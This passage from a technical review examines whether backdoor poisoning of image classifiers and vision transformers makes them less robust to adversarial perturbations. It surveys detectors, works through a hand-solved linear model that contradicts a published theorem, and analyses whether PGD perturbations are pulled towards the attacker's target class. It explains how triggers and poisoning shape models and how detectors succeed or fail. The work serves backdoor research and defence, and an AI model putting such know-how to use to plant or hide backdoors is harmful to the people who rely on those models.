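This is a loss of robustness, although the shared change was large, with a length of 10 compared with an average margin of about 0.9. The detector also correctly classified 99.4% of the many-to-many networks, whose average margin was larger than that of clean networks. Poisoning can thus make a network more vulnerable to one fixed change while making it slightly less vulnerable to changes computed for each image. The pattern was weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the detector missed between 18% and 29% of the poisoned networks, depending on the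 kind of attack.

Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, had already proposed that universal perturbations need less energy to fool poisoned networks. They defined a perturbation's energy E as the sum of the absolute changes it makes to an image. They then divided E by the share of images fooled, S, to get what they call attack difficulty:

γ = E / S.

Each perturbation was meant to make the classifier mislabel at least 80% of images. A second network then used the perturbation and its attack difficulty to predict whether the classifier was poisoned. Its predictions were correct for 92.5% of the 200 networks in TrojAI's round 0 and 92.0% of the 1,000 in round 1.

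These results show that the perturbations for poisoned and clean networks differ, but not that those for poisoned networks have much less energy. Zhang and colleagues report detection accuracy rather than the average energy for each group. Their detector also receives the perturbation itself, including a close-up of its most intense region, where traces of the trigger may appear. On round 0, the best version of the detector scored 85% without attack difficulty and 92.5% with it. Attack difficulty therefore helps somewhat, but the perturbation's appearance seems to account for most of the detector's success.

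Clean networks can also be quite weak against changes to the whole image. *DECK* (2022), a paper on defending against triggers that make such changes, measured how much images have to change before a network assigns them to another class. It found natural backdoors that made an ordinary pretrained network "as vulnerable as a poisoned one". Most planted triggers needed similar or larger changes than these natural backdoors did. For whole-image changes, a planted backdoor may therefore add little to a network's existing weaknesses.

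### Behaviour far from real images

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Model X-ray*, mapped the classes a network assigns to images on a plane in image space. Three clean images define the plane, just as three points do in ordinary space. Su and colleagues used the network to classify the image at each point of a 100 by 100 grid on the plane, then measured the share of the map assigned to the classes of the three original images.

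That share was usually smaller in poisoned networks, while the target class filled much of the surrounding area. For each of four pairings of dataset and architecture, Su and colleagues trained 20 clean networks and 20 poisoned networks for each of seven attacks. They tested whether the smaller regions could identify poisoned networks and reported the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned network looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the attacks, it was 0.892 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.944 and 0.980 on the other three pairings. The difference between clean and poisoned networks grew as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 20%, which makes it more likely that poisoning caused the difference.

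A smaller region on these maps does not necessarily mean a smaller margin. The maps extend beyond the three images by five times their spread in each direction, so the triangle between the images takes up less than 1% of each map. Most of the points are extrapolations that look like no real photograph, and poisoning could greatly change how a network classifies them without changing how it classifies points close to a real image. A map that covered only small changes around one image would come closer to measuring margins.

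However, networks poisoned with the warping attack WaNet had larger regions for the clean classes than unpoisoned networks did, and Su and colleagues suggest that WaNet may make clean images more robust. Their other test, which checks whether a single class dominates the map, did not detect blended triggers. Both attacks alter the whole image, so the shrinking may be more typical of some triggers than of poisoning in general.

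Poisoned and clean networks differ even more on very noisy inputs, which are again far from real images. Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, added increasing amounts of random noise to images and recorded how often a network remained highly confident in some class. A clean CIFAR-10 network was more than 99% confident on 0.6% of very noisy inputs. Five networks with patch backdoors were that confident on 89.0% to 99.9% of them, although their accuracy on ordinary images was within 0.3 points of the clean network's.

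Erichson and colleagues describe the poisoned networks as less robust to noise, but their score measures confidence rather than errors. They also got nearly the same scores from pure noise, so the original image hardly matters at these noise levels. They show mathematically that small noise has an average effect of zero on every class score, in both poisoned and clean networks, so noisy inputs drift towards one class only when the noise is larger.

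A similar pattern can appear without poisoning. Early in training, a clean network also became more confident as the noise increased, and this tendency faded as training went on. The comparison used only one clean network for each dataset and architecture. Erichson and colleagues also chose the noise level for each after seeing where the clean and poisoned networks differed most. Choosing it this way is reasonable when designing a detector, but it makes the gap look as large as possible.

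### Noise around triggered images

Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Smoothing*, used noise closer to individual images. They made 250 noisy copies of each image and recorded the share pₖ that the network assigned to each class k. Their measure of how much the answers vary is the entropy of those shares,

W = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

which is zero if every copy gets the same class. In poisoned networks, W was much lower for images with the trigger than for images without it. The more reliably a trigger worked, the lower W tended to be, with a correlation of −0.77 across CIFAR-10 networks.

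So once the trigger is present, noise rarely changes the network's prediction. This goes against the intuition that triggered images occupy a small region surrounded by their original class. But this result comes from comparing two kinds of input to the same network, so it doesn't show whether untriggered images are less stable than they would be in a clean network. Testing that would require comparing W for the same untriggered images in poisoned and clean networks.

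Grosse and colleagues ran the trigger search from Neural Cleanse on both clean and poisoned networks to check whether only backdoors create such stable regions. Predictions were about as stable under noise with the patterns it found as with a planted trigger. Ordinary universal perturbations gave inconclusive results. A stable region around a strong pattern is therefore not a sign of damage from poisoning.

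### Changing the weights instead of the image

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, perturbed the network instead of the images. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias, a constant added to the neuron's input, by 1 + ξ. They used PGD to find the values of δ and ξ for each neuron, all between −ε and ε, that most increased the loss on clean images.

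Wu and Wang compared three CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture: a clean one, one poisoned with a BadNets patch and one poisoned with the Input-Aware attack. At every budget for changing the weights and biases, both poisoned networks made more errors than the clean one, mostly by predicting the target class. Wu and Wang attribute this to some neurons that are almost inactive on clean images and become active when the trigger appears. A modest increase in these neurons' weights and biases can activate them without the trigger.

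Their repair method supports this explanation. Using 500 clean images, they took networks poisoned in six ways and removed the neurons most sensitive to these disturbances. The average attack success rate fell by 96 percentage points, while accuracy on clean images fell by only 1.5. The sensitivity seems to come largely from a limited set of neurons that carry the backdoor, rather than from general fragility.

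Someone who can only alter images can't multiply a neuron's weights, and a small change to an image may not produce the same activity inside the network. Three networks are also too few to show how much clean networks differ. The experiment does suggest a way poisoning could shrink margins, since an image perturbation might sometimes activate the same silent neurons.

### Why a good detector doesn't imply a large loss

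TRODO, a scanner for poisoned networks, provides indirect evidence. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, argue that poisoning leaves "blind spots", where a network mistakes unfamiliar images for familiar ones. TRODO looks for these blind spots by distorting photographs until they no longer properly belong to any of the network's classes, then running PGD on each distorted image to raise the network's confidence in its top-scoring class. If confidence rises much more than it would in a clean network, TRODO reports a backdoor.

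Mirzaei and colleagues tested TRODO on five image datasets. For each dataset and labelling scheme, they used 160 clean networks and 160 poisoned ones, 20 from each of eight attacks. TRODO's average accuracy in telling them apart was 90.7% when all triggered images went to one class and 87.5% when the new label depended on the old one. When TRODO had no clean images from the network's own dataset, accuracy fell to about 79% for both schemes.

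On TrojAI, the scanner's accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 86.2% in rounds 0 to 4 and was 61.3% in round 11, where guessing would score about 50%. Accuracy also depended on which images the scanner distorted. For CIFAR-10 networks, it was 96.8% with photographs from STL-10, a similar dataset, but 78.7% with pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. If poisoning weakened networks in all directions, we would expect the choice of images to matter less.

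Mirzaei and colleagues pair these experiments with theorems about simplified networks, but the scanner itself measures neither margins nor errors on ordinary images. Even a scanner that did measure margins could be very accurate when the loss of robustness was tiny. Suppose the average margin follows a bell curve among clean networks and another among poisoned ones, with the same standard deviation s and with means a distance d apart. If half the networks are poisoned, the best cut-off classifies a share

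Φ(d / 2s)

of them correctly, where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 90.7% requires a gap of about 2.6 standard deviations. If clean networks typically differ from one another by 1%, a 2.6% loss of margin is enough. An attacker would barely notice such a loss, but a detector could use it.

The formula also implies that detection can be poor despite a large average loss of robustness, if the networks differ greatly in architecture and training. A score of 61.3% on TrojAI's round 11 therefore doesn't show that the poisoned networks there are as robust as the clean ones.

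Edraki and colleagues found both large and small reductions in margin. On TrojAI's round 0, poisoned networks had 40% smaller margins on average, and the detector's accuracy was 85%. On CIFAR-10, many-to-one backdoors reduced the margin by less than 3%, and overall detection accuracy was 98.7%. Detection was more accurate where margins shrank less because the detector used the shared direction as well as the margin.

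### The missing comparison

The most useful evidence would be robust accuracy or minimum perturbation sizes for poisoned and clean networks that are otherwise the same. Such comparisons remain scarce, even in work from 2025 and 2026. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) judges backdoored models by clean accuracy, F1 score and attack success rate, none of which measures margins. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) runs PGD on poisoned networks, but mainly to test whether the perturbations activate the backdoor.

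Some papers report robustness under attack but compare the wrong pair of networks to answer this question. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) gives a backdoored network's accuracy under PGD before and after adversarial training, which measures the benefit of that training rather than the harm from poisoning. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) reports how the loss under attack changes as the poisoning rate rises. With adversarial training, the loss on test images was 0.09 at a poisoning rate of 5% and 0.19 at the highest rate tested. But those networks had hardly learned the backdoor, which worked at most 5% of the time.

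*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares networks backdoored through poisoned data with networks whose weights an attacker edited directly. The edited networks classified adversarial examples made with PGD 4 to 47% more accurately. Poisoning may make networks less robust in a way that editing does not, or editing may make them harder for PGD to attack, perhaps by making their gradients less informative. Testing a clean network with the same attack would help distinguish these explanations.

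A better experiment would train perhaps 20 clean networks and 20 poisoned ones for each backdoor attack, with the same architecture, training schedule and set of random starting points. Poisoning rates should range from below 1% to the 10 or 20% common in detection research. For every test image, several strong adversarial attacks would search for the smallest change that causes an error, in both the L∞ and L2 norms. The results should include the full distribution of the sizes of these changes, since the average could stay the same even if some images had become very easy to misclassify.

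Two extra controls would help identify the cause. One set of networks would train on triggered images with their correct labels, to show the effect of the pattern alone. A second set would train on untriggered images with the same number of wrong labels, since mislabelled data might reduce margins without creating a backdoor.

The experiment should also measure the distance to the target class separately from the distance to the nearest other class. The margin is the smaller of the two, so it can shrink just because the target class has moved closer. If only the distance to the target class falls, poisoning has added one shortcut to an otherwise unchanged classifier, but if both fall, it has weakened the classifier more generally. Researchers could run a rough version of this experiment without training anything, because *BackdoorBench* provides poisoned networks for download, some at poisoning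 rates of 1, 5 and 10%.

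## Is there a theoretical reason for a trigger to weaken the whole model?

Theory gives good reason to expect a poisoned model to become more sensitive in some directions, especially those in which ordinary inputs hardly vary, but much less reason to expect a general loss of robustness. The paper that introduced the TRODO scanner contains the theorem that comes closest to establishing a general loss, but a linear model simple enough to solve by hand contradicts it.

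### The claimed bound

Mirzaei and colleagues define adversarial risk as the average amount by which an attacker can raise a function h, such as a network's loss or output, using a change no longer than α:

R = E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ α of h(x + δ) − h(x) ] ≈ α · E‖∇ₓh(x)‖.

For small α, the risk is approximately the budget α times the average length of the gradient, which measures how steeply h rises around a typical input. For a linear model, h(x) = w · x, the approximation is exact and the risk is α‖w‖.

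Their Theorem 1 concerns a fixed model given unfamiliar inputs. If the input distribution's moments of one order k (such as its means, or its mean squares and products) shift by an amount s, the risk is at least α(K|s| − G), where K depends on the model's derivatives of order k + 1 and G is the length of its average gradient on the original distribution. This might help explain why TRODO works better with distorted images than with ordinary ones, but the theorem doesn't assume the model is poisoned, so the bound applies equally to clean models.

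Theorem 2 is about poisoning. The training set has n clean points and m poisoned ones, each made by adding the same trigger t to an ordinary input and giving it the target value. The model is fitted by least squares. Mirzaei and colleagues claim that as n grows, the risk satisfies

R ≥ c · (m/n) · ‖t‖

for some positive constant c, once (m/n)‖t‖ is large enough. They state this for linear models and for two-layer networks that behave almost linearly in their weights during training. If it were true, adding more poison or using a larger trigger would eventually make the model steeper without limit.

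### A linear model solved by hand

Suppose the inputs have mean zero, variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The clean outputs are w* · x, where w* has length 1 and is perpendicular to the trigger. The target value is 1. Write r for m/n and T for the trigger's length ‖t‖. With unlimited data, least squares minimises

‖w − w*‖² + r[ ‖w‖² + (w · t − 1)² ].

The first term is the error on clean points. The bracket is the error on poisoned points, whose outputs should all equal 1 although the underlying inputs vary. Setting the gradient to zero gives

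(1 + r)w + r(w · t)t = w* + rt.

Splitting this into a part along the trigger and a part perpendicular to it gives the solution. The weight along the trigger is

rT / (1 + r + rT²),

and the remaining weights shrink from w* to w*/(1 + r). With one poisoned point for every ten clean ones, so that r = 0.1, the results are:

| Trigger length T | (m/n)‖t‖ | Weight along trigger | Length of whole gradient | Change in output when trigger is added |
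|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.913 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.150 | 0.921 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.914 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.909 | 1.00 |

As the trigger's length T grows, the weight along the trigger rises to a peak of about 0.151 at T = 3.3, then falls. A long trigger needs little weight because it changes the output by its length times the weight. Past the peak, the backdoor keeps getting more effective while the model becomes less sensitive to each unit of change in that direction.

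The whole gradient is shorter than the clean model's in every row, and for any r and T in this example, because fitting a constant output to varied inputs shrinks the ordinary weights by more than the trigger adds. The result depends on the target value, however. At r = 0.1, the poisoned gradient can be longer than the clean gradient only if the target value is more than about 2.8 times the typical size of a clean output. In a classifier with labels −1 and +1, the two labels have the same magnitude.

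### The gap in the proof

The table contradicts Theorem 2. In the table's middle columns, (m/n)‖t‖ grows a hundredfold while the gradient stays below 1, and at larger T no positive constant c can satisfy the inequality. The example meets all the theorem's assumptions. The trigger is the same for every input, the clean outputs are exactly linear, the poisoned inputs come from the same distribution as the clean ones, and the inputs' covariance matrix is invertible, so the inputs vary in every direction.

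The error is in the last step of the proof. The fitted weights are a matrix times a vector, Ab. A is n times the inverse of XᵀX + X′ᵀX′, where X contains the clean inputs and X′ the triggered ones, and b is the average product of inputs and outputs. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that the norm of A stays above a constant and that the norm of b grows at least in proportion to (m/n)‖t‖, then multiply the two. But a matrix's norm is the most it can stretch any vector, so multiplying the norms gives an upper limit on the length of Ab. A lower limit would require the least that A can stretch a vector.

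In the example, b is w* + rt, which grows with the trigger. But A shrinks vectors most in the trigger's direction, by a factor of 1 + r + rT². When T is 100, the part of b along the trigger is 10, and A divides it by about 1,001. The proof for two-layer networks uses the same step, with the network's gradients in place of the inputs.

Pixel values are bounded, so one could fix the theorem by considering only triggers up to some maximum length. It would then hold in the example, but it wouldn't show that poisoning has any effect. For r = 0.1 and T up to 10, the poisoned model's gradient is always longer than 0.9 and (m/n)‖t‖ is at most 1, so c = 0.9 works. The clean model's gradient has length 1, so it satisfies the same inequality. A lower bound on the poisoned model's risk shows that poisoning raised the risk only if it exceeds an upper bound on the clean model's risk.

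A model can also have a steeper gradient without being easier to fool. If the sign of w · x decides the class, an input's margin, meaning its distance from the decision boundary, is |w · x| / ‖w‖. Halving all the weights would halve the adversarial risk but leave the boundary and every margin unchanged. In the example with normally distributed inputs, the average margin is 0.80 for the clean model and for every poisoned one, although their gradients differ. Poisoning tilts the boundary by about 9 degrees when T is 3, which changes the class of about 5% of ordinary inputs. This lowers clean accuracy without changing the average margin.

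### The same rise and fall in other models

The pattern isn't peculiar to this example. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, studied two classes of inputs that form bell-shaped clouds, with about as many dimensions as training points. The attacker takes inputs from one class, adds a trigger of strength α and flips their labels. For the squared loss, the average weight along the trigger is approximately

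Aα / (B + Cα²),

where A, B and C don't depend on α. This is the same shape as in the hand-solved model, with a single peak at α² = B/C. Flynn and colleagues also prove that the weight eventually falls towards zero for the logistic loss, which classifiers commonly use. That loss is almost flat once an answer is confidently right, so very strong triggers contribute little to training. With far more training points than dimensions, the fitted model converges to the one that training on the clean points alone would produce.

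A ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% of the data poisoned by a 2-by-2-pixel trigger, showed a similar pattern. As the training trigger grew stronger, clean accuracy rose, while the attack success rate peaked and then declined. The test trigger stayed at a fixed strength in this experiment, whereas in the hand-solved model it grows with the training trigger, so its effect on the output keeps increasing.

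Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, isolated the effect of poisoning by giving random labels to random inputs, so that there was nothing genuine to learn. Without regularisation, the weight along the trigger tends to

2αθ / (1 + α²θ),

where θ is the poisoned share of the data. The weight in any fixed direction perpendicular to the trigger tends to zero. Poisoning therefore adds a systematic sensitivity to the trigger and none to other directions chosen in advance.

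### Room for a second classifier

Manoj and Blum (2021) argue in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that an attacker can use a model's spare capacity to make it learn "two classifiers in one", an ordinary one for real inputs and another for triggered ones. On this account, a backdoor need not harm ordinary predictions at all.

They measure this spare capacity with a quantity called memorisation capacity. Take a family of classifiers, a distribution of ordinary inputs and a correct classifier h*. The memorisation capacity is the largest number k of separate sets of inputs, X₁ to Xₖ, such that for every way of assigning one of the two labels to each set, some classifier in the family

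- gives each set its assigned label, and
- agrees with h* on ordinary inputs with probability 1.

The sets must therefore be ones that ordinary inputs almost never fall into, such as the set of images with a white square in the corner.

Linear classifiers provide the simplest example. Suppose inputs have d coordinates, but all the ordinary ones lie in a flat subspace with only s dimensions. Photographs of a fixed scene with a permanently black border would be like this, since the border pixels never vary. Let v be a direction perpendicular to the subspace, and let the trigger move an input a distance T along v. If the correct score w* · x always lies between −M and M, the attacker wants training to find

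ŵ = w* + (2M/T)v.

On an ordinary input, v · x is zero, so the score does not change. On a triggered input, the score rises by 2M, which makes it at least M, and the classifier predicts the positive class. The attacker can do this separately in each unused direction, so the memorisation capacity is at least d − s.

Manoj and Blum assume that the learner finds a classifier with no training errors and that the attacker's trigger doesn't change an input's true class. Under these assumptions, they prove that a backdoor attack is possible if the capacity for triggered sets is at least 1 and impossible if it is zero. The number of poisoned points needed doesn't depend on the number of clean ones, so the poisoned share can be arbitrarily small if the clean dataset is large enough. A bound proportional to m/n would then approach zero even though the backdoor worked perfectly.

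An attacker may not need to know which directions are unused. If there are enough spare dimensions, a random direction will usually work because it lies almost entirely outside the subspace. But linear classifiers have a capacity of zero when ordinary inputs fill a solid convex region. Any change to the boundary would then alter some ordinary predictions, so the attacker couldn't hide a backdoor this way.

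More flexible models can have spare capacity even when ordinary inputs fill the whole space. In Manoj and Blum's example, a classifier on the interval from 0 to 1 may switch labels up to d times, but the correct labeling needs only s switches. The classifier can use the spare switches to mislabel isolated points, which an ordinary input has no chance of hitting. Neural networks are far more flexible than this classifier, so they probably have plenty of room for a backdoor, although training may not find the classifiers that the theory allows.

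### Steep in one direction

Poisoning can change a classifier's margin on an input without changing its prediction. In Manoj and Blum's linear example, perturbations within the subspace of ordinary inputs have exactly the same effect as before poisoning. But an attacker who can change any coordinate can now also move along v, where the poisoned classifier has a weight of 2M/T, which is large if the trigger is short.

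The hand-solved model shows how much this can matter. Suppose ordinary inputs vary along the trigger with standard deviation σ instead of 1. The weight along the trigger becomes

rT / ((1 + r)σ² + rT²).

With r = 0.1 and a short trigger, T = 0.1, the weight is 0.009 when σ is 1 and about 9 when σ is 0.01. In the second case, the poisoned gradient is nine times as long as the clean one, and the average margin falls to roughly a tenth of what it was. Poisoning has added one very steep direction and made the model slightly less steep in every direction perpendicular to the trigger. Someone who measured only margins might conclude that the model had become fragile everywhere.

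This case is closest to the intuition behind Theorem 2, but the effect doesn't grow in proportion to (m/n)‖t‖. If σ is exactly zero, the weight is 1/T at any poisoning rate, so a larger trigger makes the model less steep. The theorem's proof also excludes this case because it assumes that inputs vary in every direction.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, show why attackers might prefer such directions. They call an attack successful if, as the training data grow, the poisoned model's errors on both clean and triggered inputs shrink as fast as a clean model's errors on clean inputs. For bell-shaped data, the best trigger of a given length points in the direction where the data vary least. For the attack to succeed, the trigger's length must still grow slowly, in proportion to √(ln n), where n is the number of training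 points. But if the data don't vary at all in some direction, a trigger in that direction succeeds however short it is. Flynn and colleagues also found that low-variance directions were the most effective, both in their theory and in the ResNet-18.

Manoj and Blum also prove a result that does compare poisoned and clean models. Suppose a linear classifier must give scores of at least 1 to one class and at most −1 to the other. For a successful trigger t, some input x has w · x ≤ −1 and w · (x + t) ≥ 1. Subtracting gives w · t ≥ 2, and therefore

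‖w‖ ≥ 2/‖t‖.

The poisoned classifier's margin can't exceed half the trigger's length. The best clean classifier has ‖w‖ = 1/γ, where γ is its margin on the training data, so a trigger no longer than γ makes the weight vector at least twice as long and cuts the margin by at least half.

This limit has no practical effect for large triggers. The white square has an L2 length of about 2.6, so the limit only caps the margin at 1.3, which is more than undefended networks usually have. In a network with curved boundaries, the new boundary may also be much nearer to the triggered image than to the ordinary one.

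### A backdoor can be a local bump

Linear models can't confine a backdoor to one region, since a weight that affects triggered inputs affects every input equally. Kernel regression can, and Granziol uses it as a model of very wide neural networks in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026). Its prediction for an input is a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training points. With a bell-shaped similarity of width ℓ, a tight cluster of poisoned points adds a bump to the prediction. If the bump raises the output by Δ at a distance ρ from the cluster's centre, its slope there is

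(ρ/ℓ²) · Δ.

When ρ is much smaller than ℓ, the slope is close to zero even though the backdoor works fully. The model's output barely changes around a triggered input near the centre, which agrees with what Grosse and colleagues found: noise rarely changes a network's prediction once the trigger is present.

The output still has to change somewhere between an ordinary input and its triggered version, and the bump is steepest at a distance ℓ from its centre. But at a distance of 4ℓ, its height is about 0.03% of the maximum and its slope is almost as negligible. If ordinary inputs are that far from the centre, poisoning hardly affects their predictions or their margins against small changes.

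Granziol assumes that poisoned points form a tight cluster and dominate the prediction near the trigger. In real networks, these points tend to cluster in the internal features, so distances between the images may be a poor guide to how tightly they cluster. In experiments with a deep residual network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the attack became effective at lower poisoning rates than were needed for the network's most sensitive input direction to line up with the trigger. A backdoor can therefore work even when the network is more sensitive to other changes in the input.

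### Wrong labels as a separate cause

Dirty-label poisoning also adds mislabelled examples, which could weaken a model for reasons unrelated to the trigger. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) proves that fitting wrong labels perfectly creates adversarial vulnerability for any distribution of data. Random wrong labels do nearly as much harm as the same number chosen to do the most harm. One plausible explanation is that a network has to assign a small region around each mislabelled image to the wrong class, and other images of the true class may lie close to those regions.

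A strong trigger should reduce this effect. It moves the mislabelled images away from ordinary ones and gives the network a simple rule that fits all their labels at once, so the network doesn't need a separate pocket for each image. A very weak trigger barely moves them, and the poisoning is then little more than label noise. This may partly explain why clean accuracy rose with trigger strength in Flynn and colleagues' ResNet-18, though they did not measure margins.

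Label noise is the only mechanism considered here that would weaken a model in many directions at once, and it doesn't require a trigger.

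## Do adversarial perturbations push images towards the attacker's class?

In some poisoned networks, a perturbation meant only to cause an error sends a third or more of all images to the attacker's target class. In others, the target class gets no more than its share of the errors. The largest disagreement is between two teams that poisoned very similar networks on the same dataset. One team found that over 40% of attacked images reached the target class, while the other found that about 1% did.

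### Counting where the images land

The test runs untargeted PGD on clean images and counts how many end up in the target class. If errors were spread evenly, that class would receive 1 in 9 images (11%) with ten classes and 1 in 99 (1%) with a hundred, though a clean network is a better baseline. Researchers can also poison several networks, each with a different target class. If the favoured class changes whenever the target does, it can't just be a class that would attract many errors without poisoning.

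An outsider could use such a pull to find out which class the attacker chose, without knowing the trigger. The pull would also give information about margins, because an untargeted attack tends to end in a class whose boundary is close. If the target class gets 40% of the images instead of 11%, its boundary is probably the nearest one for many more images than before.

### Evidence for a pull

Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, poisoned CIFAR-10 networks with the warping attack WaNet, using each of the ten classes as the target in turn. They then made adversarial examples from 10,000 images. Whichever class was the target, the poisoned network classified more than 40% of the adversarial examples as that class. With a clean network, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

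That even spread is consistent with the uneven errors of clean networks, because the count pools images from every class. Cat images can be misclassified mostly as dogs and truck images mostly as cars, while each class still receives about the same number of images overall.

*Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of this work, reports the same pull with blended triggers and faint wave patterns, on ten ImageNet classes as well as CIFAR-10. The pull appeared under both the L2 and L∞ norms, and also with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of setting a fixed limit on the change's size.

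The all-to-all backdoor, which moves each triggered image to the next class in the list, gives the most convincing evidence. Adversarial examples again landed most often in the class the attacker had assigned to their original class. A single class that attracts adversarial examples from all the others can't produce that pattern, because each class has a different target.

Mu and colleagues set the perturbation's hyperparameters separately for each backdoor attack. If they chose values that made the pull towards the attacker's class clearer, a fixed standard budget might show less of it. A backdoor can also work without producing this pull. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* found no such bias in networks whose weights an attacker had edited directly.

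### The backdoor-neuron explanation

Mu and colleagues suggest that poisoning creates "backdoor neurons", which respond to the trigger and raise the score of the target class. PGD changes the image in the direction that increases the loss fastest, and activating these neurons may be an efficient way to increase it. Wu and Wang's experiments with perturbed weights, described earlier, fit this idea, since most of the extra errors in their poisoned networks were also misclassifications as the target class.

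Mu and colleagues compared the internal features of adversarial examples with those of triggered images. For WaNet, the average distance between them was 48.1 when the adversarial examples came from a clean network and 15.9 when they came from the poisoned one. For blended triggers, it was 124.2 with the clean network and 75.1 with the poisoned one. Niu and colleagues found that a poisoned network's adversarial examples were closer to triggered images than to a clean network's adversarial examples.

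The fall in average distance is weak evidence that PGD affects backdoor neurons, because both teams took the features from just before the network's final layer. Images that the network puts in the same class tend to have similar features there, however the earlier layers processed them. The network put over 40% of the adversarial examples in the same class as the triggered images, so the average distance would probably have fallen even if PGD had affected no backdoor neurons.

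They also prove a theorem for linear classifiers. Suppose the attacker adds a fixed pattern P to ℓ training images, there are K classes, and the classifier separates the ordinary images with margin τ. For a small enough perturbation budget, the share of an adversarial perturbation's length that lies along P is at least

(√2 − 1)A / √[ (√2 − 1)²A² + (A + B)² ],

where A = ℓ‖P‖² and B = √2·K / (exp(τ) + K).

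More poisoned images or a larger trigger raises this bound, but never above 0.38, the value it approaches when A is much larger than B. A value of 0.38 allows an angle of 67 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger, with only 15% of the perturbation's squared length along the trigger, so Mu and colleagues' conclusion that the perturbation is "very similar to the trigger" is too strong. But 0.38 is still far above chance, since a random direction in the space of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values would typically have a value of about 0.02.

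Niu and colleagues assume that the training images occupy only some of the available dimensions. A trigger can then lie in an unused direction, and in the hand-solved model such a trigger can create one very steep direction. The theorem therefore reasonably explains how a pull towards the attacker's class could arise, but real triggers may not lie in unused directions.

### The same test on transformers

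Karayalçin and colleagues ran the test on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and pass information between them. They downloaded poisoned networks from BackdoorBench, all with backdoors targeting class 0, and attacked 3,200 clean images per network using five steps of PGD with an L∞ bound of 8/255.

Their attacks include three that the earlier sections did not describe by name. TrojanNN uses a patch designed to excite particular neurons, SSBA adds a nearly invisible pattern that differs from image to image, and BPP slightly reduces the number of colour levels. The appendix gives the number of images that reached the target class, which works out as follows for poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 10%:

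| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-10, 5% | CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-100, 1% | CIFAR-100, 5% | CIFAR-100, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 14.2% | 14.8% | 19.6% | 0.6% | 5.5% | 7.6% |
| TrojanNN | 18.3% | 19.9% | 17.8% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Blended | 21.0% | 18.3% | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| SSBA | 16.8% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 0.2% | <0.1% | <0.1% |
| WaNet | 11.4% | 34.7% | 37.6% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
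| BPP | 32.2% | 59.3% | 20.5% | 28.9% | 31.2% | 41.5% |
| Even spread | 11% | 11% | 11% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

On CIFAR-10, the WaNet results at the two higher poisoning rates come close to the 40% that Mu and colleagues reported. Most of the other results are above 11%, but that doesn't establish that poisoning pushes images towards the attacker's class. The shares for TrojanNN, blended triggers and SSBA hardly change between 1% and 10% poisoning, which we would expect if this transformer mistakes many attacked images for class 0 whether or not it was poisoned. Testing a clean transformer, or one with a different target class, would show whether this is the reason.

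On CIFAR-100, the target class receives less than its even share of images under blended triggers and SSBA. Karayalçin and colleagues conclude that the pull is "largely confined to datasets with fewer classes", but their figures only partly support this. Under BPP, the target class receives 29 to 41% of the images, about 30 to 40 times its even share. Under WaNet it receives 4%, about four times its even share, compared with a little over three times on CIFAR-10. Karayalçin and colleagues note that some other classes attract about as many images as the target does in the BadNets and WaNet networks, so those two results may have nothing to do with the backdoor, but the BPP result is much too large to dismiss that way.

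On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, PGD moved 3.8% of attacked images to the target class when the network was poisoned with SSBA at 5%, and 69.5% when it was poisoned at 10%. The trigger worked almost equally well in both networks, with success rates of 98.9% and 99.3%, so the attack success rate is a poor guide to how often PGD moves images to the target class. With only one network per setting, it's impossible to tell how much of the difference in PGD results is due to the poisoning rate and how much to chance in training.

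### Do the perturbations follow the backdoor?

An image can reach the target class without using the backdoor, just as a clean network can mistake a bird for an airplane. Karayalçin and colleagues tried to separate the two routes by looking inside the transformer. They first found the backdoor direction r at each layer, which is the average shift in the network's internal features when someone adds the trigger to an image. They then measured the shift v that PGD caused in each image's features and computed the cosine similarity,

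cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (‖v‖ ‖r‖).

A value of 1 means the perturbation moves the features exactly in the backdoor direction, 0 means it moves them perpendicular to that direction, and −1 means it moves them in the opposite direction. The measurements use the class token, a running summary of the image from which the transformer makes its final prediction.

In the CIFAR-100 network with WaNet at 5% poisoning, the average similarity halfway through the network was 0.68 for images that reached the target class and −0.12 for the rest. For BPP, the averages were 0.77 and 0.32. The perturbations that moved images to the target class seem to use the backdoor, since the similarity appears well before the output layer. BPP images that ended up in other classes had also moved partly in the backdoor direction, on average.

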